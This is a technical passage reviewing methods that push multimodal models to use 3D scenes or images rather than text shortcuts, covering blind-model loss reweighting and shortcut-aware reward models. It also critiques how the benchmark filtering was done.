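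### Weights from a blind model

To train models that use the scene more, Ma and colleagues give each word of the reference answer a weight:

weight = log p_blind(word | text) / log p_current(word | text)

loss = −Σ weight × log p_current(word | text, scene)

The blind model is trained beforehand and stays fixed while the current model trains. The weighting is meant to emphasize words that are hard to guess from the text. The printed formula leaves the scene out of both probabilities in the weight, but elsewhere the paper describes comparing a blind model with a full 3D model, which would include the scene in the denominator. The table shows both versions of the weight for three invented words.

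| Word | Blind model | Current model, no scene | Current model, with scene | Weight as printed | Weight with the scene in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs the scene, not yet learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs the scene, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 10.3 |

Neither version singles out the word the model most needs to learn. The printed weight is 1 whenever the current model predicts a word as well as the blind one, and the alternative gives more weight to words the model has already learned. Using the blind model's log-probability alone would give both words that depend on the scene about 22 times the weight of the easy one.

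If training can change the weight, it can also lower the printed loss without improving the prediction with the scene. For example, the loss is 0.69 when all the probabilities are 0.5, and it falls to 0.21 if only the current model's probability without the scene drops to 0.1. Holding the weight fixed during each update prevents this, but it also undermines the paper's theoretical argument, which depends on the weight changing with the model. The released code may handle this differently.

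Whatever the exact rule, the method changed the results considerably. The figures are percentages.

| Training | LEO, SQA3D | LEO, Real-3DQA | Chat-Scene, SQA3D | Chat-Scene, Real-3DQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 22.1 |
| Blind | 50.6 | 13.6 | 51.4 | 14.4 |
| Reweighted | 48.2 | 29.3 | 48.9 | 33.9 |

The gains on Real-3DQA are hard to interpret because the filter deleted questions that the SFT models got right, regardless of how the reweighted models did on them. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a new model also gets 50 right, but these are 35 of the deleted questions and 15 of the others. It scores 25% on the filtered test, compared with 17% for the old model, even though it is no better overall. Retraining LEO with ordinary SFT and a different random seed would show how much of the 10-point gain comes from this effect.

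On the full test, both reweighted models did worse than the blind ones. Judging by the published percentages, reweighted LEO gained about 150 correct answers on the questions that the filter kept and lost about 290 on those it deleted. Ma and colleagues argue that such losses don't indicate weaker 3D understanding. The blind version of Chat-Scene had correctly answered 413 of the 591 questions that the reweighted version newly got wrong, so they see these as lost shortcuts. But the scenes still contain the answers, and a model that had learned to read them should find those answers there. Losing these questions therefore means that the model gave up a shortcut without fully learning to use the scene instead.

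The reweighted models also attended more to the 3D tokens, but a removal test would give more direct evidence that they use the scene more.

### Reward models that judge by the wording

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, apply reweighting to reward models, whose scores for answers are used to train another model by reinforcement learning. A reward model trains on pairs of answers to a question about an image, labelled to show which is preferred, and learns to score the preferred answer higher. If its scores depend on the answers' wording alone, the other model will learn the same shortcut.

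Li and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets. On test pairs from the dataset they were trained on, the models averaged 91.4% accuracy, and removing the images at test time lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. One dataset, POVID, creates its rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. The insertions often add description that the question didn't ask for, so a model can identify the rejected answer without the image. A text-only reward model got 99.5% of these pairs right. Balancing the lengths of the two answers lowered text-only accuracy only slightly, so length was not the main clue.

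The models averaged only 68.1% accuracy on a dataset they had not trained on. Li and colleagues then split the test pairs by whether a text-only reward model had judged them correctly. The full models were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to shared text shortcuts, although some of those pairs may be harder to judge with or without an image.

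The training method runs a text-only reward model alongside the main one and gives more weight to pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. This gain is better evidence for reweighting than the gains on Real-3DQA, because nobody chose the test pairs based on which models had failed on them. The improved models rely less on clues that work in only one dataset, but the result doesn't directly show that they use the image more.

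### What each method needs

All these methods need the right answer, or a preference label, for every training example. They differ in what else they need.

| Method | Also needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| MolPO | A damaged input for which the right answer is no longer right | Training against an answer that is still right |
| 3D-aware reweighting | A blind model trained beforehand | Losing questions that the text made easy |
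| Shortcut-aware reward models | A text-only reward model trained alongside | Giving more weight to mislabelled pairs |

MolPO's requirement is easy to meet for road maps, where a program can recompute the answer after each edit, but harder for molecules, where finding out whether a damaged compound still inhibits HIV would take an experiment.

Reweighting needs no damaged inputs, but the training data must already contain questions that can't be answered from their wording alone. In the earlier set of 100 traffic questions, only 12% of the original error remained after the model learned to answer from the wording. If the 10 questions that require the map count nine times as much, 51% remains, nearly all of it from those 10. Reweighting would not help if all 100 questions could be answered from their wording.

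Giving more weight to examples that a blind model gets wrong also gives more weight to flawed questions. Some entity questions in ST-Bench have options that neither the series nor the graph can distinguish. A blind model would often get these wrong, so reweighting would push the full model to memorise their answers.

A text-only model also can't detect a temporal shortcut, so reweighting would emphasise questions where the source has the tallest surge and could strengthen the habit of picking Node 5. Discouraging that habit would require a comparison model that is given the text and the series but not the map.
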